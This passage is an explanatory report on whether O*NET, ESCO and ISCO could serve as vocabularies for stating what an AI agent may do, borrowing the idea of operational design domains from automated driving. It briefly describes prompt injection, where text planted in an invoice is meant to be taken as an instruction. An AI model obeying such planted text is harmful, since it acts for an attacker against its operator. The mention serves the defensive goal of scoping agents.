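# Occupational task classifications as vocabularies for stating what an AI agent may do

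## What does a fixed vocabulary of permitted tasks have to do?

A company wants an AI agent to process its suppliers' invoices, and it wants to state in writing that the agent may do this and nothing else. An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal on someone's behalf with limited direct supervision, usually by operating other software, for example to open mail, query a database, fill in a form or order a payment. A finance manager has to approve the statement, and the IT department has to set up the agent's access to match. An auditor may compare the statement with the agent's logs a year later, and a bank may want to know whether the agent that has just contacted it was allowed to do so.

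A deployment bound is a statement of what an AI agent may do in a given deployment and, by implication, what it may not. A company can write one in ordinary prose, but the wording can be ambiguous when someone has to apply it. If the bound is "process supplier invoices", it is unclear whether the agent may pay an invoice or only prepare it for payment, and whether it may update a known supplier's record when an invoice shows a new bank account. Another company might write "handles accounts payable" and mean exactly the same work, or much more.

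One remedy is a controlled vocabulary, a fixed, maintained list of terms with definitions and identifiers. A declaration may use only terms from this list. Writing one for all office work would be a very large job, but public lists of human work already exist: the US Department of Labor sponsors O*NET, the European Commission keeps ESCO, and the International Labour Organization keeps ISCO. Whether any of them would be suitable depends on what the vocabulary has to do, a question that engineers of automated vehicles have already worked through much of.

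### The operational design domain

No automated car on sale can drive everywhere, so its maker has to state where and when it can. The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to function. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated mobility, lists conditions that include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road. The standards association ASAM gives two examples in its concept paper for OpenODD, a format for writing such domains. A slow shuttle might be designed for fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system for four-lane divided motorways in dry weather.

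The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), supplies the words for such a definition and rules for combining them. It applies mainly to vehicles of automation levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves only within limits. The vocabulary is a tree with three main branches. "Scenery elements" are things that stay in place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. "Environmental conditions" covers weather, lighting and data connections, and "dynamic elements" are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. Each branch divides further. For example, scenery includes drivable area, which is divided by type into motorways, minor roads, parking spaces and so on.

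Choosing a higher term in the tree includes every predefined term beneath it, mentioned or not. A maker who lists rainfall as permitted has therefore permitted heavy rain. If the vehicle can cope only with light rain, which ISO defines as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour, the definition has to specify light rain. Similarly, a definition that includes a zone also includes everything inside it, except what the writer explicitly excludes.

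Besides inclusions and exclusions, a definition can contain conditions that tie one term to another. In ISO's example, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h when it is dry and 40 km/h when it rains. A limit can also involve time, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain. If the listed terms do not adequately describe an operating environment, users may add their own, but they must justify each new term, put it in the right place in the tree and make sure it does not conflict with an existing term. ISO also requires an objective measurement for every attribute, because the vehicle has to compare the conditions around it with the definition as it drives. When it is about to leave its domain, it should hand over to a person, drop to a reduced mode or bring itself to a safe stop.

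ASAM distinguishes two modes for handling whatever a definition doesn't list: a restrictive definition excludes it from the domain, and a permissive one includes it. The permissive mode is easy to get wrong. ASAM points out that a permissive definition that omits lane width would commit an ordinary-sized vehicle to lanes 1.5 metres wide. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) notes that OpenODD lets a writer choose the mode separately for individual attributes.

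The company with the invoices wants a restrictive bound, which is what "and nothing else" means. But the restrictive mode excludes only tasks that fall under no listed term. If the company lists one broad term, the breadth rule permits everything beneath it, so the bound is loose despite its strict default.

ISO's wording is for human readers, and machines need a more formal version. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, observe that existing standards typically rely on natural language and offer no standard way to exchange definitions between tools. They rewrote the ISO tree in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple that checks values automatically. Their template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and it has no default for which side of the road traffic uses, so the writer has to choose. ASAM (2025) released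 the first full version of OpenODD in April of that year, with spreadsheet and YAML versions of the same definition (YAML is a common text format for configuration files).

The idea has moved beyond cars. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites work by Rødseth and colleagues on an "operational envelope" for ships, which adds the human operators' capabilities to the conditions of the voyage. Extending the idea to an office agent requires a bigger change, because an automated vehicle has one task, driving, and its domain limits the circumstances in which it performs that task. The invoice agent's circumstances hardly vary, but its possible tasks range from reading an attachment to emptying a bank account, so a vocabulary for agents has to name the tasks themselves.

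### Tasks and resources

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of limiting an agent. Task scoping limits the actions or workflows it may carry out, from large ones such as drafting a financial report to small ones such as creating a database entry. Resource scoping limits the data, tools and systems it may use or change. Each affects the other, since an agent without access to the payroll system cannot run the payroll, and a well-designed agent with no payroll task has no reason to open that system.

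Resource scoping is the easier of the two to enforce. The company can let its agent read the invoice mailbox and write to the purchase ledger, and ordinary access controls will block everything else, however the agent interprets its instructions. But permission to write to the ledger may let the agent change a supplier's account number or cancel a debt as well as record an invoice. Unless the accounting software has separate permissions for these actions, the list of resources doesn't specify which of them the company wants to allow.

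The obvious supplement is a prompt that tells the agent in plain language to process invoices and do nothing else. South and colleagues consider prompts an incomplete tool for this. The person writing the prompt may give the wrong instruction. An attacker can use prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent will read, such as an invoice, in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. Auditors also find prose hard to check, because the meaning of phrases such as "sensitive data" depends on context, and when two instructions conflict, which one takes effect depends on the model.

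A prompt is also invisible to the services that an agent uses. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and gives it all the records, including a video assessment that it cannot process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone and adds a caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had received a description of the agent's limits, it could have requested a human review.

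They propose starting with resource scoping in a structured permission language, a formal notation that conventional software can enforce. A user may still write their wishes in prose; a language model translates these into formal rules, and a person reviews the result. They are cautious about writing tasks in the same notation because resources are discrete and easy to list, whereas many tasks are open-ended and can't be reduced to a set of operations. For task scoping, that leaves natural language, which they find convenient but too unreliable to use alone.

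A controlled vocabulary of tasks would partly fill this gap. People could read its terms, as they can read a prompt, and software could use their identifiers to compare declarations. The vocabulary would not enforce anything by itself. A person or program would still have to decide whether an action falls under a term, and how well they can do so depends on the vocabulary.

### Five requirements

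Together, the rules for driving and the problems with prompts suggest that a vocabulary of permitted tasks has to do five things. The examples below use invented terms.

The vocabulary's terms must let an operator permit what it intends and little else. Suppose the term closest to what the company intends is "manage accounts payable", and its definition includes approving payments and editing supplier records. Declaring that term would permit tasks the company did not intend, which is over-permission. If the company instead declares "enter invoice data", the agent may not be allowed to match an invoice against the original order, even though the company intended that. This is under-permission. Over-permission is the more obvious danger, but under-permission tends to lead to it, because an operator whose agent keeps stopping will be tempted to declare something broader.

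The vocabulary must also have a term for each of the agent's duties. Part of the invoice agent's job might be to confirm that a message from a supplier's own AI agent is genuine, a duty that no accounts clerk had when the list was written. If the list has no term for this duty, the company can leave it undeclared, stretch a term that means something else, or add its own term. Standards bodies also add terms. The British Standards Institution's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, a draft guide to ISO 34503, extends the ISO tree with attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. A term that one company adds for itself is less useful, because outsiders cannot look it up in the shared list.

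A bound may stay in force for years, so its terms have to remain stable or change in a way that people can trace. For example, the British forerunner of ISO 34503, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), explained "radial roads" as A-roads, the main roads of Britain below motorways. Three years later ISO kept "radial roads", dropped the mention of A-roads and added "primary roads", with single and dual carriageways as examples. Many A-roads are dual carriageways, so a definition from 2020 that admits radial roads could cover fewer roads when read against the 2023 list, although nobody has edited it. The older list has since gone out of use as a specification. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) is a guide to applying the ISO standard and omits what ISO superseded. Skoglund and colleagues want version control that records every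 modification to a definition with its rationale and approval, and they want changes to the underlying taxonomy to be just as easy to track. For the invoice agent, the worrying case is that merging two terms could widen its permission without anyone at the company deciding to do so.

The terms must also match the size of the agent's units of work. The agent might log that it opened an attachment, read the total, looked up the order, wrote to the ledger and emailed the supplier, all within a minute. If the vocabulary has a single term for the whole sequence, an auditor cannot use it to show which step exceeded the agent's permission, and a manager cannot use it to require a person's approval for each ledger entry. If each term covered only a single click, a declaration would need hundreds of terms, and each software update would make some of them obsolete. Driving largely avoids this problem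 because its attributes include quantities such as speed and rainfall, which instruments can measure on the road.

Finally, different people must apply the terms in the same way. Suppose two companies buy the same invoice agent and configure it identically. One treats a request for a missing order number as part of "process invoices" and declares only that term, while the other counts it as "correspond with suppliers" and declares both. A bank comparing the declarations will wrongly conclude that the second agent may do more. ISO guards against this with measurements, and it requires users to define regional names for types of road so that others can match them to the standard terms. Definitions can help with office tasks too, but there is no unit like millimetres per hour for measuring how far an action counts as correspondence.

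These five requirements conflict with one another. Finer terms reduce over-permission, but they also give people more near-synonyms to disagree about. Frequent additions improve coverage but make the vocabulary less stable. A vocabulary could do well on some of the requirements and still be useless for limiting what an agent may do, for example if everyone agreed on how to apply its terms but the terms were all far too broad.

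### Describing work and permitting it

Occupational classifications were built to describe what workers do, so that statisticians can count jobs, employment services can match people to vacancies and careers advisers can explain what an occupation involves. Faults that hardly matter for these purposes can be serious when the same descriptions are used to set what an AI agent may do.

If a description of accounts clerks omits a minor duty, a school-leaver who reads it is scarcely worse informed, but an agent restricted to the tasks in that description is prohibited from doing the omitted one. Vague wording has the opposite effect and permits too much. "Performs other financial duties as needed" describes many office jobs fairly but is too vague to limit an agent. Descriptions of human work can also leave out restraints that people are expected to have. They don't need to say that a clerk should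 not change a supplier's bank details on the strength of one email, because training, supervision and the fear of dismissal are supposed to prevent this. The company cannot assume that its agent has the same restraints.

Engineers working on automated driving face a similar problem. ASAM warns against confusing the operational design domain, which is what a system is meant to handle, with the operational domain, which is what the world contains. A manufacturer uses the design domain to state what a vehicle can do safely, but this doesn't amount to permission, because a city may still keep the vehicle off its streets. A deployment bound records the operator's decision about what an agent may do, and the operator may forbid tasks that the agent does well.

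None of this rules the classifications out. An operator can put "the agent may" in front of a descriptive term and get a sentence that reads like a permission. The question is whether O*NET, ESCO and ISCO, which were written to describe work, can also be used to state permissions.

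## How does O*NET describe work?

O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is a public database that describes occupations in the United States. Job seekers use it to learn what an occupation involves, and researchers use it to study how work is changing. An operator writing a deployment bound could use O*NET's occupation titles and its descriptions of the work people do in each occupation.

O*NET builds its list of titles on the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which US federal agencies use for job statistics. The current list, O*NET-SOC 2019, has 1,016 titles, of which 867 are SOC occupations and most of the others are finer divisions of these. Each title has a code, such as 15-1252.00 for Software Developers. The first six digits are the SOC code, and the two after the point identify O*NET's own subdivisions. O*NET collects data on 923 of the titles. The rest include military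 occupations and residual "All Other" categories.

An occupation's title alone sets a very loose limit on what an AI agent may do. If a company declared that its coding agent may do the work of a Software Developer, the company would permit everything that O*NET lists for that occupation, including supervising technicians and training users. O*NET's descriptions of work are more promising for setting limits.

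### Four levels of description

O*NET describes work at four levels of detail. The top three levels contain activities that can occur in many occupations, while the lowest contains sentences that each describe one occupation. The table gives the size of each level in the newest release, 31.0 (August 2026), with an example from software development.

| Level | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized work activity | 41 | Thinking Creatively |
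| Intermediate work activity | 332 | Design computer or information systems or applications |
| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | Modify software programs to improve performance |
| Task statement | 18,838 | Modify existing software to correct errors … |

The first three counts come from O*NET's *Element*, a page of the release's data dictionary, and the last comes from *Task Statements*, which documents the task file.

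O*NET groups work activities into three levels: generalized (GWA), intermediate (IWA) and detailed (DWA). The identifier of each detailed or intermediate activity begins with the identifier of the activity one level up. For example, a sample row in O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* lists the detailed activity "Review art or design materials" as 4.A.1.a.1.a.1. Removing the last element gives 4.A.1.a.1.a, which O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs* lists as the intermediate activity "Study details of artistic productions". Removing one more gives 4.A.1.a.1, the identifier of the generalized activity.

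Every detailed activity has exactly one intermediate parent, and every intermediate activity has exactly one generalized parent, so the three levels form a tree. An operator could apply ISO's rule for driving, that a higher term includes everything beneath it. Software could check whether one activity includes another just by comparing the beginnings of their identifiers.

### One record in the task file

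A task statement's record contains more than the sentence describing the task. An example in an earlier edition of O*NET's *Task Statements* includes the occupation code 17-2112.01, for human factors engineers and ergonomists. Release 31.0 adds the occupation's title in a separate field.

The next two fields are the task ID, 16393, and the task text, "Collect data through direct observation of work activities or witnessing the conduct of tests." The task type is "Core" (the alternative is "Supplemental"). The field "Incumbents Responding" contains 20, the date of the last update is August 2024, and the last field gives the source as "Occupational Expert". An incumbent is someone who currently works in the occupation, but given that source, the 20 respondents were presumably experts.

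The task ID would be the most useful field for a deployment bound, because a declaration could cite it to identify the exact task statement. The date and source would let a reader judge how current the description is and see who supplied it. But no field defines the words in the statement or lists similar tasks that it excludes. For example, a company could not tell from the record whether "collect data" includes recording video of employees.

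### The ratings

O*NET also publishes ratings of how relevant, important and frequent each task is. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who count the task as part of the job, and importance is an average score on a five-point scale. For frequency, O*NET gives the percentage of respondents who chose each of several categories. The ratings are published in *Task Ratings*, which has 165,780 rows covering 911 occupations. It has fields for the sample size, standard error and 95% confidence interval, and a flag for estimates with low precision.

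The ratings come from job incumbents, who do the work, and occupational experts, who know it well. O*NET reports that these two groups updated 100 occupations in release 25.0, including all three task ratings, and that release 31.0 added or updated task ratings for 205 occupations.

O*NET classifies a task as core if it has a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance of at least 3.0. All other rated tasks are supplemental, including any with a relevance below 67%, however important they are to the workers who do them.

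A task can be core even if a third of the workers in the occupation never do it, so letting an agent do every core task could permit work that many human employees have no authority to do. Forbidding all supplemental tasks could also rule out one that is essential in 60% of the occupation's jobs. None of the three scales measures how much damage a mistake would do or whether anyone could reverse it, and an operator would want to know both before handing a task to an agent.

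### From one task to the broadest activity

One of the 17 task statements that O*NET lists for Software Developers begins "Modify existing software to correct errors" and adds "adapt it to new hardware, or upgrade interfaces and improve performance". Judging by its wording, this task belongs to "Modify software programs to improve performance", one of the 18 detailed work activities on the same page. Singulariki's *Modify software programs to improve performance*, a page on an unofficial site that presents O*NET data, places that activity under the intermediate activity "Design computer or information systems or applications", which belongs to the generalized activity "Thinking Creatively".

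The terms get broader at each step, and their meaning also shifts. The task includes correcting errors, but the detailed activity is only about improving performance, and the intermediate activity is about design. O*NET defines "Thinking Creatively" as "Developing, designing, or creating new applications, ideas, relationships, systems, or products, including artistic contributions." An operator who declared this term so that an agent could fix bugs would also permit it to invent products and make art. A reader of the declaration would probably not guess that its purpose was to allow bug fixing.

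A more natural choice would be another generalized activity, "Working with Computers", which O*NET defines as using computers "to program, write software, set up functions, enter data, or process information". But the tree places modifying software under "Thinking Creatively", and each activity has only one parent. If an agent's bound permits only "Working with Computers", a manager who reads the definition will conclude that the agent may change a program, but software that follows the identifiers will treat the change as forbidden.

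Each task statement belongs to one occupation but can link to several detailed activities, and each detailed activity links to several tasks, so these links don't form a tree as the levels above them do. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* contains 24,087 links, an average of about 1.3 activities per task statement and between 11 and 12 tasks per activity. For example, Singulariki counts 14 tasks in nine occupations under the activity "Modify software programs to improve performance".

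Software Developers has 17 tasks and 18 detailed activities. Because an occupation gets its detailed activities through its tasks, at least one of these tasks must link to more than one activity. A likely candidate is the task that begins "Supervise and assign work to programmers", because the activities include both "Supervise information technology personnel" and "Assign duties or work schedules to employees".

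If a bound lets an agent assign duties but not supervise staff, it is unclear whether the agent may do a task linked to both activities. This ambiguity doesn't matter for O*NET's purposes, because a link only has to show that a task involves an activity. An operator would need an extra rule, for example that a bound covers a task only if it permits every activity linked to that task.

### How the wording works as a permission

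Many task statements join several verbs with "or", which lets one statement describe workers with different duties. For example, "Develop or direct software system testing" describes both a junior developer who writes tests and a senior developer who tells others to write them. But a rule that says "the agent may develop or direct software system testing" permits the agent to do both. A company might want to permit only the first, but it can't do so by declaring the task ID, because the ID covers both activities.

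Task statements that join several actions with "and" can cause the same trouble. One of the database tasks that O*NET lists begins "Approve, schedule, plan, and supervise the installation and testing of new products". A company may be willing to let an agent schedule installations but want a manager to approve them, and the statement covers both actions. Declaring the task leads to over-permission, and omitting it leads to under-permission unless another declared task covers scheduling.

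Some O*NET statements are near-duplicates, which is a different kind of fault. The statements for software developers and software testers about modifying existing software both mention errors, new hardware and performance, but only the developers' statement mentions upgrading interfaces. Computer programmers have a third version, "Perform or direct revision, repair, or expansion of existing programs", with its own list of purposes. All three would cover an agent that fixes bugs, but the developers' version would also let it upgrade interfaces, and the programmers' version would let it direct other people's repairs.

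Some task statements are exact duplicates. For example, "Train users and answer questions" is listed under two database occupations. Each task record belongs to one occupation, so this statement has two task IDs. Software that compares declarations by ID would therefore treat identical permissions as different. Comparing the text instead would catch exact duplicates but not near-duplicates.

The objects of the verbs are often general, too. Developers "Store, retrieve, and manipulate data for analysis of system capabilities and requirements", but the statement doesn't specify whose data or which system. "Existing software" could mean a test copy or the program that runs a company's payments. The broadest computing statement is "Write code to perform desired actions", which would permit nearly anything a program can do.

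A phrase about purpose, such as "for analysis of system capabilities", narrows the written permission but is hard to check. An auditor can see from a log that the agent retrieved a table of customer records, but usually not why. Resource scoping could supply the missing limits, but the task statement would then set only some of the limits on the agent.

Detailed work activities avoid some of these faults because of how they were developed. Dietrich, Hendrickson-Larson and colleagues edited about 4,400 descriptions of work down to just over 2,300 for the Department of Labor (*Labor Exchange Skills Project*, 2002). The department wanted terms more detailed than generalized activities but less detailed than tasks, mainly to help people write résumés and job advertisements. The editors flagged possible duplicates and vague statements. They also flagged statements with several verbs or objects,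 because these might cross from one area of work into another.

O*NET's *Summary Report* (2003) traces the first detailed work activities to this project. The *O*NET Work Activities Project Technical Report* (Hansen, Norton and colleagues, 2014) describes a later overhaul meant to make the activities more useful for career exploration and human resources.

The current labels are simpler than the task statements. All 18 on the Software Developers page begin with a single verb, though ten contain an "or", as in "Coordinate software or hardware installation". Dietrich and colleagues also required every activity statement to apply to multiple occupations, which meant leaving out details specific to one. An operator who switches from task statements to detailed activities therefore gets fewer bundled verbs but broader terms.

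### An ontology of single activities

In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the bundling altogether. They wanted to predict which kinds of work AI could perform, and found O*NET's tasks awkward for this because it is often unclear which part of a compound task matters in a given case. An auditor would have the same difficulty deciding which part of a task an agent had carried out.

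One ontology of work activities, meaning a formal specification of the activities and the relations between them, breaks O*NET's tasks into "atomic activities", each named with a verb and an object, such as "Select method". It groups these into families under more abstract "generic activities", using a combination of automated classification and human editing. The ontology contains 15,989 atomic activities and 1,113 generic ones. Since the atomic activities came from roughly 20,000 tasks, many tasks must share the same activities.

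The hierarchy starts with "Act", which has three branches: acting on information, acting on physical objects, and acting with other activities or actors. The path from "Act" to "Select method" passes through "Create information", "Decide" and "Select". The hierarchy has a median depth of nine levels, and each activity is meant to be a more specialized kind of the one above it, as a dog is a kind of mammal. O*NET's own tree doesn't follow this principle consistently. For example, it puts fixing an error in a program under creative thinking, though it isn't really a kind of creative thinking.

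The stricter relation lets activities inherit properties from broader ones. Cai and colleagues use it to estimate where AI is applicable. If AI can write, for example, it can probably write reports and emails too. An exception can override the inherited value, and they suggest that deeply personal love letters might be one. Permissions could pass down the hierarchy in the same way, with exclusions where the operator wants them. However, applicability is a hypothesis that may be wrong, while a permission takes effect as written, so an operator who permits "Write" and forgets to exclude love letters has permitted the agent to write them.

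Even in this hierarchy, an activity can have more than one parent. "Transfer information" has two, because it involves both information and other actors. A bound that permits acting on information but forbids acting with others needs a further rule to decide whether the agent may send a file. The ontology also keeps the original O*NET tasks, which are linked to the atomic activities they contain but not classified as kinds of those activities.

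Splitting the tasks also removes detail. The atomic activity "Select method" comes partly from the O*NET task "Select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs". The atomic version doesn't mention chromosomes, so as a permission it would let an agent select any method for any purpose. An operator could use atomic activities to permit scheduling without permitting approval, but would have to specify separately what the agent may schedule.

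Cai and colleagues used their ontology to classify 13,275 AI applications from an online directory. About 92% of them fell under just 6.8% of the activities, all to do with information, and none fell under "Authorize" or "Assign". Some of the applications may still authorize things, because the researchers classified each one by its primary activity. A bookkeeping tool that also approves payments could be listed under bookkeeping alone. That is reasonable for a market survey, but a deployment bound also has to cover secondary activities, and approving payments may be the one the operator most wants to forbid.

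## How do ESCO and ISCO describe work?

O*NET describes work in the United States. Most other countries count their workers using ISCO, the International Standard Classification of Occupations, and the European Commission built ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations) on top of ISCO. Neither has a file of task statements like O*NET's, so an operator using them would have to write a deployment bound from the names of jobs or skills.

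### ISCO's four levels

The current edition of ISCO, the ILO's *International standard classification of occupations 2008 (ISCO-08)*, divides all jobs in the world into 10 major groups, 43 sub-major groups, 130 minor groups and 436 unit groups. Each level adds a digit to the code. For example, accounting associate professionals are unit group 3313. The first digit puts them in major group 3, technicians and associate professionals. The second narrows this to business and administration, and the third to finance and mathematics.

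ISCO sorts jobs by skill level and skill specialisation. Skill level reflects the complexity and range of a job's tasks, and *Occupational skill level* (Statistics Netherlands, 2020) adds that higher levels require more education. There are four levels, and most major groups have only one. A table in ANC's *DEFINITIONS OF MAJOR GROUPS, SUB-MAJOR GROUPS, MINOR GROUPS AND UNIT GROUPS* puts elementary occupations at level 1, clerical, sales, farm, craft and machine work at level 2, technicians at level 3 and professionals at level 4. Managers can be at level 3 or 4. Skill specialisation depends on the field of knowledge a job requires, the tools and materials it involves, and the goods or services it produces.

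ISCO spreads related work across distant branches because skill level largely determines the first digit of a code. Accountants are in group 2411, bookkeepers in 3313 and bookkeeping clerks in 4311, and no broader category covers all three without covering much else. If an operator declared major group 3 to permit bookkeeping, the declaration would extend to 84 unit groups under ISO's breadth rule, including religious associate professionals, but would still exclude bookkeeping clerks.

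### One unit group in full

Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Unit Group 3313 Accounting Associate Professionals* reproduces the group's definition. World Of Taxonomy, a website that republishes classifications, has the rest of the entry. The table paraphrases the entry.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | They keep complete records of an organisation's financial transactions and check that the related documents are accurate |
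| Tasks | (a) Keep full financial records on general bookkeeping principles, guided by accountants |
| | (b) Check documents and records of payments, receipts and other transactions |
| | (c) Prepare financial statements and reports for set periods |
| | (d) Use bookkeeping principles to find and solve problems that come up in their work |
| | (e) Do accounting calculations with standard software |
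| | (f) Supervise accounts and bookkeeping clerks |
| Examples | Accounting assistant, bookkeeper |
| Related occupations classified elsewhere | Accountant (2411), actuarial assistant (3314), bookkeeping clerk (4311) |

The task list begins with "Tasks include", so its six tasks are typical examples. A job can belong to the group without including all of them, and it can include others. The last row excludes jobs rather than actions. A statistician can use it to place a bookkeeping clerk in group 4311, but it doesn't bar a bookkeeper from doing a clerk's work.

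The two groups share some work. Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Unit Group 4311 Accounting And Bookkeeping Clerks* begins its task list with checking figures and documents for accuracy, which is close to task (b) above. According to ESCO's *International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO)*, ISCO's groups do not overlap because ISCO is a statistical classification. That is true of jobs, which each get one code, but a similar task can appear in more than one group. If a company permitted the work of group 4311 and forbade that of group 3313, its agent would be both allowed and forbidden to check an invoice.

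The task lists have no legal force over what anyone may do at work, so a bookkeeper breaks no rule by taking on a task missing from the bookkeeper entry. The ILO publishes ISCO as a standard for labour statistics. The European Commission recommended using ISCO in 2009, but EU recommendations are not binding, and this one concerns how to classify jobs.

A company could permit its agent to do only the six listed tasks. Task (f) would then give the agent authority over the clerks, and task (d) would let it solve almost any problem it found in the books. Task (a) is done under the guidance of accountants, but the entry doesn't specify which decisions need an accountant's approval.

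### ESCO's occupations and skills

ESCO leaves ISCO's groups unchanged and adds occupations beneath them, at a fifth level and lower. Every ESCO occupation belongs to exactly one ISCO unit group and can be as broad as that group or narrower. A few unit groups contain no ESCO occupations, usually because nobody in the EU does such work for a living. ESCO's example is water and firewood collectors.

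The Commission released the current version of ESCO, 1.2.1, in December 2025. Minor releases like this one don't add or remove entries. Dublin Core, a body that maintains standards for describing data, counts about 3,039 occupations and 13,890 skills. The labels exist in 28 languages, the 24 official EU languages plus Norwegian, Icelandic, Ukrainian and Arabic.

Each entry also has a permanent web identifier. World Of Taxonomy's *ESCO Occupations 6d03eaef-1ce5-4a1e-bb41-0908e1af1b65 to ISCO-08* shows part of the record for "occupational analyst", the occupation identified by the long string in the title. Its description begins with collecting and analysing information about occupations in a field or company. The record links the occupation to a single ISCO group. A company in Portugal could cite such an identifier in a declaration, and software at a German bank could use it to retrieve the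 German label.

The skills form a separate list with its own hierarchy. Its top level separates skills, knowledge, languages and transversal skills (those useful in nearly any job). According to alphagov's *Taxonomy Evaluation Document ESCO FINAL*, a UK government review, each entry has a type, either "skill/competence" or "knowledge", and a description of the concept. It also has one preferred term and a number of alternatives in each language. ESCO does not distinguish between a skill and a competence.

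ESCO links skills to occupations. A skill is essential to an occupation if workers usually need it whoever employs them, and optional if the need depends on the employer or setting. Several occupations can share one skill, so ESCO avoids O*NET's duplicate records. Two companies that declare the same skill for different jobs would therefore cite the same identifier.

The links are less useful as permissions. "Essential" means that a worker needs the skill, which doesn't justify letting an agent use it unsupervised. The number of links also depends partly on the editors. For version 1.2.1, the Commission revised the links of occupations that had too many skills. If an operator had declared that an agent may use "all essential skills" of one of these occupations, the revision could have changed what the agent was allowed to do.

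### Jobs, abilities and actions

The three classifications differ most in what a single entry names.

| | ISCO unit group | ESCO skill | O*NET task statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it names | A group of similar jobs | Something a person knows or is able to do | Something that workers in one occupation do |
| Number of entries | 436 | About 13,900 | 18,838 |
| Identifier | Four-digit code | Web identifier | Task ID |
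| Added explanation | Definition, typical tasks, examples, related jobs elsewhere | Description, alternative terms | None that defines its words |

A permission needs to name an action, such as "the agent may check supplier invoices", so that it can be compared with a log of what the agent did. A job title covers many actions and leaves most of them unstated. Naming an ability is also unsuitable, because an agent may be able to do something that its operator wants to forbid. For example, an invoice agent may be able to write a payment order but not be allowed to send one.

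O*NET's task statements are therefore the closest of the three to what an operator needs, even though they combine several verbs. An ESCO skill can still work if its label reads as an action. For example, an invented entry called "check invoices" would make sense after "the agent may", although ESCO would use it to mean the ability to check invoices. Knowledge entries are unsuitable because permitting an agent to know accounting law doesn't specify what it may do with that knowledge.

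People who design tests for hiring or licensing usually begin with the tasks of a job and infer the knowledge, skills and abilities that a worker needs for them, as Dorsey and Oppler of the US research organisation HumRRO explain in an OECD chapter on comparing AI with human capabilities. A limit on an AI agent written in terms of skills would require the opposite inference, from an ability to the tasks it allows. This is much less certain because one ability can serve many tasks. Arithmetic, for example, is needed both to check an invoice and to set a salary.

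Dorsey and Oppler want an assessment of AI to start from a taxonomy that covers a wide range of occupations. It should describe both the work and what the work demands of workers, at several levels from specific to general. They suggest O*NET, which describes work at four levels and has separate lists of knowledge, skills and abilities. ISCO also has a hierarchy, but every level consists of groups of jobs. ESCO adds skills but has no separate list of tasks.

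They want several levels because of a trade-off between fidelity and generalisability. Specific descriptions fit one occupation closely but reveal little about others. Judging AI on a 160-question licensing exam for each of O*NET's roughly 1,000 occupations would require about 160,000 expert judgements, few of which would apply to other occupations. General descriptions need fewer judgements but fit each job less well. Dorsey and Oppler doubt that anyone can fix the right level in advance, because it depends on the decision being made. An operator faces a similar choice between specific terms, which limit an agent tightly, and general ones, which make it easier to compare agents in different jobs.

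### The crosswalk between ESCO and O*NET

A company that uses the same agent in Europe and the United States may want to translate its declaration between ESCO and O*NET. The European Commission and the US Department of Labor have published a crosswalk, a table that matches the occupations in the two classifications. ESCO's stated purposes include job matching, retraining and statistics.

The work ran from mid-2021 to mid-2022. ESCO's data team adapted BERT, an early language model, to turn occupation titles and descriptions into lists of numbers that the team could compare for similarity of meaning. For each O*NET occupation, the model produced a list of the ten most similar ESCO occupations. A member of the ESCO team then decided how each pair was related, a second person checked the decision, and a third stepped in if they disagreed. The Department of Labor reviewed the results, and the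 two teams discussed any remaining disagreements.

The team worked in three batches and used people's decisions in each batch to choose a better model. The best model ranked 85% of the exact matches first among its suggestions. People still had a lot to correct, and the model was not used to decide the type of match.

In an exact match, the two occupations have the same scope. In a narrow or broad match, one occupation has a wider scope than the other, and in a close match, the two are similar but do not match exactly. A second version of the table adds related matches, which ESCO regards as lower-quality data because neither the second check nor the American review covered them.

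The crosswalk between ESCO and O*NET gives every ESCO occupation at least one O*NET match, but only an exact match would preserve a permission. A broader match would let the agent do more than was originally permitted. The crosswalk also matches only occupations, so a company that has declared individual O*NET tasks can't use it to find the corresponding ESCO skills.

Even occupations rarely match one to one. Giles (2026), in *The boring part first*, used the ESCO–O*NET table as a step towards linking O*NET to ANZSCO, a classification for Australia and New Zealand. ESCO's sports, recreation and cultural centre managers correspond to two O*NET occupations, while O*NET's legislators correspond to more than one ESCO entry. The next table, from the Australian statistics office, goes no lower than ISCO's unit groups, so all of ESCO's finer occupations were lost. Most O*NET occupations were still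 linked to ANZSCO, but Giles warns that some may be in the wrong group and advises users to check the ones they rely on.

Some of the loss comes from differences between the jobs themselves rather than from the tables. alphagov's *Taxonomy Evaluation Document ONET FINAL* points out that American and British jobs with similar titles may differ because the two countries have different laws, technology and industries. For example, the law might require a qualified person to sign a document in one country and allow a clerk to send it in the other. Matching the job titles would not reveal this difference.

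### How far do O*NET tasks and ESCO skills agree?

In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) used both sources to estimate how much of the world's work people could delegate to AI agents. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated all 18,796 task statements in O*NET 30.2 on a four-level scale. At the first level, an agent has no meaningful role, and at the second, it helps a person step by step. At the third, partial delegation, the agent can do substantial parts alone, but a person must do at least one essential step or review the work. At the fourth, full delegation, the person only assigns the task and accepts the result. When the models disagreed, the lower rating counted.

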